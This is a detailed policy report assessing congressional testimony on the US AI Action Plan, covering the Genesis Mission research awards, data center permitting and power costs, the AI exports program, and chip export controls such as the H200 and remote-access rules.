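In a request published by the Association of American Universities, a research coalition that supports the laboratories asked for $9.5 billion for the Office of Science in 2027. It argued that the office needed a larger overall budget because the government had given it new duties, including Genesis.

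### Agencies, awards and the platform

Kratsios largely met his six-month aim of bringing in other agencies. On July 22 the White House said that more than 15 would contribute funding, data or research facilities. The Department of Veterans Affairs plans to use the Energy Department's supercomputers to train models that detect disease earlier, drawing on health records and genetic data from its Million Veteran Program. NASA and the Energy Department plan to search more than 150 petabytes of space data, enough to fill about 150,000 one-terabyte hard drives. The veterans' records will need much stricter privacy controls than telescope images. Progress with foreign partners was slower, and the White House said only that announcements on international engagement would follow.

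The Energy Department chose its first research projects the same day. It had invited applications in March for $293 million in funding. Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, reported that small awards would be worth $500,000 to $750,000 and large ones $6 million to $15 million over three years. According to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), universities lead 168 of the 278 selected projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four.

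One nuclear energy project will receive $60 million over three years, about a fifth of the total. The other 277 average less than $1 million each. Selected projects were not guaranteed the money, because the department still had to negotiate each award and could withdraw. In October, the department added 12 large awards worth $159 million and six small ones, and put the first-year total at 297 projects.

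By early 2026 the department had identified 26 challenges, more than the 20 the order required, and Gil had promised a basic working version of the platform within the year. By July the department had awarded $320 million for the platform's development. The winning teams were to get access to AI agents, companies' models and the laboratories' computers, which suggests that at least parts of the platform were close to ready a month before the August deadline. But the order required more than giving researchers access, because the department also had to show the platform working on one of the challenges.

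Gil said in October that the teams with large awards had "already demonstrated what is possible" by combining AI with scientific expertise, data and computing. The announcement described each project's goals, such as simulating a fusion device or finding better ways to extract rare-earth elements, but it did not report a discovery. That is not surprising, because even the first teams had been selected less than three months earlier, but it means the awards are not yet evidence that American science has become more productive.

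### Criticism from researchers and policy experts

IFP, a think tank, supported the mission but thought its 26 goals were too many. The order compares Genesis to the Manhattan Project, which had one goal. IFP urged the department to choose a few challenges and set numerical targets for them, so that anyone could later check whether it had met them. The department had already done this for nuclear energy, where it aimed to build reactors twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. IFP also wanted the department to decide whether its first priority was solving particular problems or building a platform for all scientists, since the two need different resources.

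When the White House expanded the mission in July, it listed 18 national challenges across the government, from childhood cancer to roads and nuclear weapons parts. Involving more agencies brings in more data, as Kratsios wanted, but also makes it harder for the administration to define success.

Other critics worried about research outside the mission. When the Energy Department reorganized in late 2025, science journalist Adrian Cho reported fears that the new AI office would take money and programs from the Office of Science. "We can't abandon the rest of science," one longtime observer told him. Asad Ramzanali, OSTP's chief of staff under President Joe Biden, welcomed the new awards but told Liu he was concerned that the administration was also proposing to cut NSF's budget by 55%. AI models for science depend on data that other researchers have collected, often for unrelated reasons.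 For example, AlphaFold, the Nobel Prize-winning system that predicts protein structures, was trained on a public database that began at one of the Energy Department's laboratories.

By November, news reports were alleging that Gil's office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Gil disputed the reports in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The dispute is hard to settle because most of the mission's money comes from the department's regular annual budget, and IFP found that the 26 challenges draw largely on research already under way at the laboratories. Some of that research may have become part of Genesis without any money moving. But any new projects the department pays for out of a fixed budget leave less money for its other work.

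## Data centers, electricity and building permits

Kratsios told the subcommittee that the administration's efforts to remove red tape for AI construction had been "enormously successful". He gave no figure for permits issued, months saved or data centers built, and no member asked for one. He based this claim mainly on an executive order that was less than six months old and under which federal agencies still had work due.

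### The permitting order

Trump signed the order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on the day the AI Action Plan came out. It covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work, roughly the average use of 80,000 American homes. It also covers what they depend on, including chips, transmission lines, gas pipelines, and equipment for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power. Wind and solar are not on the list.

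A project qualifies if it meets any one of four tests:

- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million.
- It adds more than 100 megawatts of electric load.
- It protects national security.
- The secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

The order already defines a data center project as one needing more than 100 megawatts, so the $500 million test matters mainly for other projects, such as chip factories and power lines.

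The order offers these projects financial support, such as loans and grants, and lighter environmental review. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), agencies must study the environmental effects of major federal actions, which can include issuing a permit or funding a project. The order tells agencies to use categorical exclusions more, which exempt types of action that normally do no significant harm. It also presumes that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger a review. The developer of a $10 billion campus could therefore borrow $4.9 billion from the government without a NEPA review of the loan, although a federal permit to build on wetlands might still require one.

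Other provisions would take longer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was to ease rules under the clean air and clean water laws and write guidance on reusing polluted industrial sites. The Army was to consider a nationwide permit for data centers, which would let many similar projects build in protected waters under one set of conditions. The EPA's guidance and the Army's review were due on January 19, 2026, five days after Kratsios testified.

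### The first projects and federal sites

The order also steers large projects into FAST-41, a federal process set up under a 2015 transportation law. Developers still need the same permits, but the agencies reviewing a project agree on a joint timetable and publish it on a public dashboard that shows which agencies are late.

No data center was in FAST-41 when Kratsios testified. The Permitting Council (2026), the federal agency that runs FAST-41, announced the first on April 2, more than eight months after Trump's order. The project would expand a campus near Richmond, Virginia, where the company QTS already operates four data center buildings. QTS expects to start construction by January 2028. In June, the Permitting Dashboard's *QTS Richmond Technology Park Data Center 5 (RIC5)* (2026) showed that agencies had completed none of the four required reviews and expected to finish them in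 June 2027.

A much larger project, SB Energy's planned 10-gigawatt data center complex in southern Ohio, gained FAST-41 coverage in June, according to the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026). Its capacity would be 100 times the order's threshold, and it would have its own gas-fired generation. The campus would occupy a decommissioned Energy Department site and nearby private land.

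FAST-41 may save these developers time. Broadband Breakfast's *First Data Center Project Enters Federal 'FAST' Permitting Program* cites the council's claim that projects in the process get a final decision nearly 18 months sooner, on average, than comparable projects outside it. But that figure comes from other kinds of infrastructure, since no data center had been through the process. Participation is also voluntary, so some of the difference may arise because better-prepared developers choose to join.

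Work on federal land was also at an early stage. The outside audit of the plan, the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), found that the Energy Department had identified 16 possible sites in April 2025, three months before the plan. The department later chose four for a first round. At one of them, the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, it picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a data center with its own power supply. The two had not signed a final lease, and the project still needed permits and safety and security reviews.

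By August 27, 2026, the Wilson Center had found no completed data center, added power capacity or measurable time saving that it could attribute to the plan. It blamed the general difficulty of building in America more than the administration. Thirteen months is a short time to plan and build a large data center, so the finding does not mean the policy failed. But if there was no measurable result in August, Kratsios is very unlikely to have had one to report in January.

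Any later speedup will be hard to credit to the order alone. Willson (2026) reported in *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping* that a court ruling had narrowed the reach of the Clean Water Act and let new data centers move quickly through federal permitting. Those projects would have saved time even without the AI Action Plan.

### Federal, state and local hurdles

Franklin, the Florida Republican, asked which federal statutes most hindered construction and how Congress could change them while respecting environmental review. According to Lima-Strong's transcript, Kratsios thought Congress could improve NEPA and the main federal laws on air and water pollution. But he said most bottlenecks were state and local, and that the administration had done everything it could to remove federal hurdles.

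This answer weakens his claim of enormous success. If state and local rules cause most of the delay, removing federal rules will not speed up most projects by much.

Kratsios was largely right about where the obstacles are. Liu, Thornton and Stock reported in *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (2026) that the vast majority of data centers are on private land and need approval from state and local governments. Local resistance has also grown. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reported polling in which 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. In the November elections, voters passed more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict construction, including at least 17 outright bans.

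The administration's campaign against state AI laws would not remove these obstacles, because the federal law it proposes would leave data center infrastructure largely to the states.

Congress made further federal changes in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on December 3, 2026. The law limits the length and scope of reviews under NEPA and the Clean Water Act and restricts lawsuits over permits. Geman (2026), in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, reported that it also gives the federal government more power to approve large transmission lines. The law resolves much of Franklin's question, but it resulted from years of lobbying by many industries, so the AI Action Plan deserves only part of the credit.

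The House passed the bill 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favor, according to *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy* (Blum, 2026). Renewable energy companies wanted new power lines to carry electricity from windy and sunny regions to cities. Most environmental groups opposed the bill because it would also speed up gas pipelines and gas-fired power plants. The bill would make existing permits harder to revoke, which would protect wind and solar farms from an administration hostile to them. But *Data center impact hotly contested in federal permitting fight* (Lavelle, 2026) reported fears that the bill would also lock in the Trump administration's decisions on federal land.

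The law limits some state powers, such as the power to challenge a project over water quality. But states and towns can still use zoning and other rules to block data centers, and newly elected Democratic governors in at least nine states campaigned on pausing or restricting them.

### Electricity as the main limit

Nick Begich, an Alaska Republican, asked what most limited the physical expansion of AI. Kratsios said power was the growing bottleneck, and that the country had to get deregulation, grid reliability, permitting reform and nuclear energy right.

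The evidence supports Kratsios. Gibbs (2026), in *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers*, cited research by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory showing that new connections commonly take four to seven years where the grid has little spare capacity. Some utilities quote up to a decade. Pennsylvania had 1.5 gigawatts of data centers in operation and 32.2 gigawatts proposed. Developers may never build many of the proposed centers, but even a fraction would need new power plants and lines.

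These waits limit what faster permitting can achieve. A developer who gets a building permit 18 months early gains little if the utility cannot supply power to the site for another five years.

The Energy Department has offered about $1.9 billion for transmission upgrades, including replacing wires with ones that carry more power. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity, ordered all six regional grid operators it oversees to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers and other large users. As of August, the Wilson Center had found no evidence that either step had added transmission capacity or shortened the wait to connect. The Genesis Mission is also meant to use AI to help the grid, but Kratsios gave Babin no timetable.

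Nuclear power will take longer still. Small modular reactors typically produce up to about 300 megawatts each, and their designers hope to lower costs by making parts in factories. Fusion releases energy by joining atoms instead of splitting them. No commercial fusion plant exists, and Kratsios told Babin it was a hope for "the decades to come".

Franklin said the House had just passed a bill with almost $1.8 billion to demonstrate small and advanced reactors. Kratsios replied that the country was "very close" to commercially viable small reactors and that the Army expected to have one working at a military facility by 2028. Even if the Army meets that date, one reactor on a base would not show that companies can build many of them at a competitive price. The Ohio campus alone would need more than 30 reactors of 300 megawatts each to supply its 10 gigawatts.

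### Power behind the meter

Kratsios also credited the administration with letting data centers generate their own electricity. Generation is "behind the meter" when it is on the customer's side of the utility's meter, as with rooftop solar panels or a data center's own gas turbines. A data center can also be co-located with a power plant, meaning it is built next to the plant and takes electricity directly from it, with little or no use of the public grid.

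Kratsios told Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat, that the Biden administration had banned behind-the-meter generation and that data centers "had to by law tap into the larger grid". He said FERC changed this under Trump.

FERC's decisions do not support the claim of a ban, and factories and hospitals ran their own generators long before Biden took office. The best-known dispute over co-location during his presidency concerned an Amazon data center beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. An existing agreement allowed the plant to supply the data center directly with up to 300 megawatts. In November 2024, FERC rejected a request to raise the limit to 480 megawatts but left the agreement in place. The vote was 2 to 1, and both commissioners in the majority were Republicans. FERC is also an independent commission, so its decisions were not simply Biden administration policy.

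Kratsios was right that FERC later acted to make co-location easier, though it did so by ordering clearer rules in one region, not by lifting a national ban. In December 2025, FERC found that the rules of PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., were too unclear about co-located customers. According to *Spotlight BYOG* (2026), by the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group, FERC ordered PJM to write rules that would protect reliability and keep costs from shifting to other customers.

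The effect of on-site power on other customers depends on where the power comes from, though Kratsios called it "obviously" beneficial to them. If a data center builds a new gas plant and uses all its output, other customers do not have to share their supply. If it takes the output of an existing nuclear plant, the grid loses that electricity and has to replace it, possibly at a higher price. A data center with on-site power may also rely on the grid when its plant shuts down, and someone has to pay to keep that backup capacity available.

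### Who pays for the electricity

McBride had asked what the administration was doing for communities worried about their water, power supply and bills. Data centers can raise household electricity bills in two ways. If demand grows faster than supply, the wholesale price goes up. Utilities may also build new lines and substations for a data center and spread the cost across all their customers.

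Kratsios cited a social media post from a few days earlier in which Trump said technology companies should pay for their own expansion. He also said Microsoft had announced that week that it was committed to paying 100% of the generation costs whenever it built a data center. As he described it, the pledge covered the cost of producing electricity but not necessarily of delivering it. It was also one company's promise, and he did not say how anyone would enforce it.

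McBride also asked whether federal money was encouraging liquid cooling, which pumps coolant past computer chips instead of using air. She said it could cut energy use by up to 90%. That figure probably refers to the energy used for cooling, since the chips themselves still need power. Kratsios said the technology sounded "amazing" and suggested finding out who was working on it and getting them funding. He then said he hoped companies would have enough incentive to become more efficient on their own. He did not address her concern about water.

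The White House later turned Trump's demand into a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary commitment by companies to cover the costs of powering their data centers. Utilities were already introducing new electricity rates for data centers, and Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat’s answer to Trump’s ratepayer protection pledge* describes these rates as essentially binding versions of the pledge. Customers who sign up for these rates have to pay them, whether or not they have made a public promise.

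Members of Congress from both parties wanted to go further. In July 2026, a House committee approved the Ratepayer Protection Act, which one supporter said "codifies President Trump's ratepayer protection pledge", according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands*. The bill would only require state regulators to consider making data centers pay for power plants, transmission and local lines. E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill* reported that Google and Microsoft backed it.

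The permitting law that Trump signed in December made part of the pledge binding. EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026) reported that large computing customers covered by the law, including AI data centers and cryptocurrency miners, must pay all transmission costs assigned to them. How much this protects households depends on which costs regulators assign to data centers. For example, a new line may serve both a data center and a growing town, and the two could reasonably disagree about how to split its cost. FERC has 90 days from the signing, until early March 2027, to propose rules for dividing such costs.

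## Selling American AI and chips abroad

The administration wants other countries to build their AI systems with American technology, but it also wants to keep the most advanced American chips away from China. Kratsios defended both policies in January. They can conflict, because a buyer in a third country may smuggle chips to Chinese companies or rent them computing power over the internet. The Commerce Department's trade promotion staff run the American AI Exports Program, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chip exports to license.

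### The American AI Exports Program

Trump's order of July 23, 2025, gave Commerce 90 days to set up the program. Commerce selects groups of companies, called consortia, that offer foreign buyers a package covering every layer of AI: hardware, systems for collecting and labeling data, models, security and applications. Few companies make all of these, so a chipmaker, a cloud provider and a software company might apply together.

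The program developed over 16 months:

- October 2025: Commerce started the program.
- January 14, 2026: Kratsios told the subcommittee that a request for proposals would come "soon".
- July 2026: Commerce had received 78 applications.
- November 16, 2026: Commerce named the first 33 consortia.
- November 30, 2026: Companies could begin applying for help with specific deals.

Commerce therefore needed another ten months after the hearing to choose the first packages.

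American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments and other customers from a "menu", according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). The chosen consortia also get priority in talks between governments, faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, though the agency that receives a referral still decides whether to lend.

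Stan reported no completed sale under the program, with or without federal financing. By early December, the first consortia had been in the program for less than three weeks, so even a quick sale would probably still have been under negotiation.

Unlike the first round, the deal-by-deal applications do not require a full package. This should suit many buyers better, such as a country that already has data centers and wants only software for its hospitals. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes an office that Commerce is also setting up as the main gateway for these exports.

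Winter-Levy and Tawil argued in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (June 2026) that the government should use the program as a tool of economic statecraft. They warned against using it to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

Salesforce, a business software company in one of the 33 consortia, shows why this is a concern. Its package combines its cloud system, data management software and AI agents, which can run on Salesforce's models or other companies'. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. If one of those governments buys the package, the program may have contributed little. It would have made more difference if the buyer would otherwise have chosen a Chinese supplier, or if no private bank would finance the sale. The new deal-by-deal applications may make the problem worse, because a company that asks for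 help with a specific deal has probably already found its customer.

### Why Kratsios wants to sell early

Daniel Webster, a Florida Republican, asked what would happen if the world adopted China's AI standards. According to Lima-Strong's transcript, Kratsios answered by describing his experience with 5G mobile networks in Trump's first term. The Chinese company Huawei was selling its network equipment across the developing world, and Kratsios traveled to warn other countries' technology ministers that the equipment had back doors and that better Western equipment existed. He said "the damage had already been done" by then, and he wanted the United States to be first this time.

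The comparison fits some layers of AI better than others. A phone company with Huawei equipment on thousands of towers would have to pay a lot to replace it. A data center full of American chips is similarly hard to replace, because the chips are expensive and engineers write software to suit them. But a hospital that uses an American chatbot could perhaps switch to a Chinese one within weeks. Early buyers of American chips and data centers are therefore more likely to stay with American suppliers than early buyers of American models.

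Kratsios also argued that the opportunity was temporary. He said that the United States had the best chips, models and applications, but that China was "running ahead just as fast" and that he could not say how long the lead would last.

Nick Begich, the Alaska Republican, asked which countries were best prepared to host AI infrastructure. Kratsios named none and said the administration was still deciding where to focus the exports program. He said people often misunderstood what host countries needed. Training a leading model takes a huge number of chips, and he thought only the United States, China and "maybe a couple others" had the money and desire to do it. Most countries need only enough computing power for inference, or running a model that is already trained. A health ministry could use it to summarize patient records, for instance. Kratsios therefore wanted export packages small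 and cheap enough for individual countries.

Smaller installations make the program more realistic, since far more governments can afford a modest data center than a training cluster. They are also less useful for training a rival to the best American models. But many small shipments are harder to track than a few large ones, and a smuggler could combine chips from several of them.

Kratsios said the packages would help countries develop "sovereign AI capabilities with American technology". Such a country could keep its data at home and decide how to use its models, but it would still depend on American companies for repairs and new chips, and on the American government for export licenses.

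### The Biden-era diffusion rule

Kratsios contrasted the exports program with what he called President Joe Biden's "disastrous diffusion rule", which BIS published in January 2025, in the last days of Biden's term. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries in different tiers. It would also have controlled exports of some models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

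Kratsios said that Biden wanted to withhold American technology from partners and allies, and that this left the market open to China. That is partly fair. Biden's export rule would have let 18 close allies buy almost freely, but it would have limited sales to most other countries, including some NATO members such as Poland. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, told Kratsios that he and another committee member had written to object that the rule could slow American innovation and push allies toward other suppliers.

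The opposing argument is that chips spread easily once they leave the United States, so limiting each country's purchases reduces the number that can reach China through middlemen, even if officials never identify them.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but had still not formally repealed it when Kratsios said Trump had turned the page. Morrison Foerster found that the lack of a formal repeal left companies unsure about parts of the rule that had restated older BIS guidance.

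### Chinese open-weight models

Sheri Biggs, a South Carolina Republican, told Kratsios that China was taking the lead in open-weight models, with more than a dozen on the market. American companies had mostly kept their best models closed. She said many countries and companies prefer open-weight models because they can run them on their own computers, adapt them with their own data and keep that data private. She asked how this threatened the American position and what the government could do.

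Kratsios said China was giving its models away because it was behind. A company with a weaker product can still win users by making it free. But he agreed that open models had "tremendous benefits" and expected many countries in the exports program to want them, so he wanted "a viable American option".

As evidence of progress, he cited NSF funding for research on open models and an American model he called "Chat OSS", probably OpenAI's gpt-oss. He said the model was, by some measures, among the most downloaded in the world. He also hoped that the start-up Reflection would release an open frontier model during 2026.

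His explanation of China's motives is plausible, but the risk Biggs described remains. A free model that is a few months behind the best could be good enough for a government that wants to summarize tax records. By December 2026 the strongest open-weight models were still Chinese and still some months behind the best closed American models.

Open-weight models also complicate selling a complete American stack, because a country can buy American chips and run a Chinese model on them. The chipmaker makes a sale, but the American model developer does not, and the customer's engineers learn to build applications around the Chinese model.

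Webster asked whether making source code more widely available would help other countries adopt American standards. Kratsios said open models could speed up exports of the whole stack. For the same reason, he had directed NIST to prioritize its work on international AI standards.

### Opposition to global AI governance

Kratsios opposes global AI governance at the United Nations, the G7 and APEC, meaning rules or institutions that many governments would create together. He also defends American companies against other countries' "stifling regulatory regimes", which are laws that individual foreign governments already have.

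In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the members of a new UN scientific panel on AI, but the General Assembly approved them by a large majority. That same month, Kratsios told an international AI summit in New Delhi that the administration rejected global governance of AI.

Foreign laws affect American exports more directly than UN panels do. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever it is based, so an American consortium supplying a European hospital would have to follow it. Kratsios objected that the act is a single law for all industries, but its requirements depend on how risky a use is. It bans a few uses, sets strict requirements for high-risk ones such as hiring and medical devices, and sets much lighter ones for most others. He could still be right that the act is burdensome, especially for small companies whose products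 count as high-risk.

The United States also needs other governments to help enforce its chip controls. Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reported that American and Singaporean officials jointly inspected a cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country does not enforce American export controls but does not want companies to use Singapore to evade them. Such help does not require a global AI institution, so the administration can seek it without contradicting itself. But governments may be less willing to help if Washington rejects the rules they want in return.

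### What the H200 rule allows

On January 15, 2026, the day after Kratsios testified, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it easier for China to buy the H200, a chip from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. The H200 predates Nvidia's current Blackwell generation. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended a "presumption of denial", under which BIS would normally refuse a license. BIS now considers each application on its merits.

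The change covers chips below set limits on processing power and memory speed. AMD's MI325X, a competitor to the H200, also qualifies. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so companies cannot design new chips for the Chinese market that fall just below the limits.

Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, asked Kratsios whether supplying the world with chips was the right way to keep American technology the industry standard. Kratsios used the rule to show that the administration was being careful. His description was mostly accurate, but some of the limits are less absolute than he suggested:

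| What Kratsios said | What the rule says |
|---|---|
| China can buy H200s equal to at most 50% of US customer volume | Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of shipments of that chip for use in the United States |
| American companies get their chips first | The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for American customers' chips |
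| Chinese companies cannot buy H200s for data centers abroad | BIS will presume that it should refuse a license, but can grant one |
| Blackwell chips and the next generation, Rubin, are not available to China | The presumption of denial remains for chips above the performance limits |

The 50% cap rises as Nvidia ships more H200s to American customers, and will stop rising if those customers switch entirely to newer chips. AMD's chip has its own cap, so China's total purchases can exceed half of American H200 shipments.

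Kratsios's summary leaves out some of the rule's safeguards. An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips before export to confirm their performance. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, and the application must list remote users that are based in China, Russia, North Korea or several other countries, or owned by companies based there. These conditions make the rule stricter than his summary suggests, though BIS has to rely heavily on what exporters and buyers report.

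The rule loosened export controls, because the previous policy was to refuse almost all the exports it covered. Kratsios called the rule "pretty robust" and said the administration was not "opening the floodgates", and the rule did stop short of allowing unlimited sales.

### Whether the chips would help China's military

McCormick supported the sales. He compared the contest over chips to the one between videotape formats, which VHS won by becoming the standard. If Chinese companies use American chips, their engineers write software for those chips and Chinese chipmakers lose customers. McCormick was not worried about copying, because he thought a country that copies another's technology stays behind it.

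Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar case. According to the Associated Press, he argued that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while bans would push Chinese chipmakers to improve. But China can buy American chips while developing its own, and Chinese officials have a strong reason to do both because Washington could cut off supplies again.

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist who has designed chips, objected that the H200 was "not trivial". He asked whether it could help design nuclear weapons, biological weapons or nerve agents, or run military logistics. He said government experts would answer yes, and asked how the administration planned to prevent such uses after delivery.

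Kratsios replied that China already had chips that could do all of this. Foster said some of those chips were stolen and that "more is better".

Kratsios's reply is partly persuasive about nuclear weapons, which several countries designed with computers far weaker than a modern laptop. China has had both nuclear weapons and supercomputers for decades, so the H200 would not give it a wholly new capability. But the reply leaves out quantity. An army that can test 100 designs for a missile or a toxic chemical in a month may be able to test 10,000 with more chips. If China's existing chips made additional ones harmless, the administration would also have no reason to cap H200 sales or withhold Blackwells.

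Foster then asked about users who rent computing power, including North Koreans who might pay with stolen cryptocurrency. He mentioned confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip processes it, so the data center's owner cannot read it. Kratsios said the government could see who the end users were when exporters applied for licenses.

Foster pointed out that knowing who a user is does not reveal what work they are doing. A customer could claim to be developing drugs while designing a nerve agent, and the two tasks can use similar software. Kratsios returned to his point about existing chips, and Foster ran out of time. The H200 rule requires checks on customers and forbids military uses, but it includes no reliable way to detect this kind of deception.

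### Location checks and the GAIN AI Act

Biggs reminded Kratsios that the AI Action Plan told Commerce to explore ways of verifying where exported chips are. She asked him for examples and asked how Congress could help. He said the best Nvidia chips remained under export controls and that the administration would follow the issue closely, but gave no example.

One method estimates a chip's distance from the time a signal takes to travel. A server in a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip sends back a reply that only it could have produced. Signals in fiber-optic cable cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. That could show that a chip sold to a customer in Malaysia is not in Beijing, but not which building it is in or who is using it.

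Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026, that it would require some AI data centers outside the United States to use a tool that verifies the location and identity of their chips. Biggs had asked about the idea more than ten months earlier. Nvidia also planned to hire three more compliance and security officers. Its chief executive was preparing to face questions in Congress at the time.

McCormick asked about the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. He opposed the bill because he thought American companies would lose foreign customers. Kratsios took no position on it but said BIS already had the powers it needed. He gave Franklin much the same answer about export control law in general and deferred to BIS and the Commerce secretary on any changes.

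The H200 rule already contains a version of the bill's main idea, since exporters must certify that American customers will not have to wait. BIS can change that rule at any time, whereas only Congress could repeal the act.

### Approvals and smuggling since January

By late November 2026, the Commerce Department had approved sales to Chinese buyers of about 880,000 less advanced American chips, including the H200 and the MI325X, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee records reported by the Associated Press. The approvals allow companies to ship the chips but don't show that they did, so Chinese buyers may have received far fewer.

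A 50% cap can allow a large number of exports. If all 880,000 approved chips were H200s, Nvidia would have had to ship 1.76 million H200s to American customers to stay within it. The Pentagon has linked some of the approved buyers to the Chinese military, which makes Foster's questions more pressing. Kratsios's answer also has limits, because knowing who the buyers were did not always stop the sales.

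Smugglers have also moved chips without approval. In a Texas case, investigators said a smuggling ring had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. In a separate case, prosecutors charged three people linked to a California company with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of servers containing advanced Nvidia chips.

The best-known allegations concern Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought chips from Nvidia. American authorities are investigating whether it sent large numbers of advanced chips to Chinese companies.

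Chinese companies operating abroad also made Kratsios's assurance that China could not get Blackwells harder to defend. In May, BIS confirmed that these companies needed licenses for such chips wherever they were based. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let some of them buy Blackwells without licenses. Trump administration officials disagreed about whether there had been a gap.

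### The November rule on remote access

In January, Kratsios stressed that a Chinese technology company could not buy H200s for a data center in Malaysia. But it could try to rent chips in a Malaysian data center that someone else owned, and renting can be almost as useful as owning for training a model.

BIS restricted this in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on November 19. Its main changes are:

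- Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that they know will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries.
- Data centers already providing this much to such companies must get a license by mid-February 2027 or risk losing access to future exports.
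- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a license, because BIS considers the risk of smuggling there too high. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.
- Chip factories face stricter checks on the companies whose designs they manufacture.

Morrison Foerster's briefing puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. This is roughly 760 H200s. A Chinese company could rent fewer without triggering the rule, but 760 chips are far too few to train a leading model in a reasonable time. BIS counts linked data centers as one to stop companies from dividing a large project among several sites.

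Under the rule, BIS will decide license applications for larger rentals case by case, a milder policy than its presumption against selling advanced chips to the same Chinese companies. The rule also exempts the systems that online stores and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. That exemption may be hard to police, because the chips that rank videos can also train other models.

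*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, praised the rule and said China had exploited gaps in export controls for years. This fits poorly with Kratsios's assurance in January that the government had the tools it needed. BIS may already have had the legal power to close this gap, since it issued the rule without a new law, but it had not yet used that power.

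The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Kratsios had told members of Congress to take questions about export controls to BIS and the Commerce secretary, but officials elsewhere in the administration also shaped this rule.

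The November rule also formally repealed most of Biden's diffusion rule, 18 months after BIS announced that it would not enforce it. The administration now has a narrower version of the same idea, with extra licensing for five countries instead of limits on most of the world. The five include some of the larger potential markets for American AI. A Malaysian company that wants to build its own data center with Nvidia chips needs a license, while an American cloud company building one in Malaysia can use the exemption. That makes it easier for Malaysia to rent American computing power than to own it, which does not fit well with Kratsios's promise of sovereign AI.

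BIS filed the rule for publication on November 16, the same day Commerce named the first 33 export consortia. One benefit for those consortia, faster license reviews, became more valuable in the five countries that day. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster advised companies to address the computing threshold and how BIS adds up linked data centers.

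## AI education and job training

In his written statement, Kratsios included AI education and job training among the work still to be done. Under questioning, he gave a longer list of efforts the administration had already started. Some were older than the AI Action Plan, and others relied on companies and employers for most of their funding.

### The task force, the challenge and the pledge

Trump signed his order on AI education on April 23, 2025, three months before the plan came out, according to the White House web page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. Kratsios told the subcommittee that the administration considered the issue too important to wait for the plan. The early date supports his claim that the issue was a priority, but it also makes the order weak evidence that the administration was carrying out the plan.

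The order created the AI Education Task Force, which Kratsios and First Lady Melania Trump lead. It coordinates federal agencies' work on AI in schools. States and school districts decide what public schools teach, so the task force can offer lessons and training but cannot require schools to use them. Kratsios said he wanted children to understand what AI is good for, when not to use it and how it goes wrong.

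The same order set up the Presidential AI Challenge, a contest for students and educators. Applications opened through NSF in August 2025, according to the hearing charter. Kratsios said students would present their projects to Trump at the White House in spring 2026.

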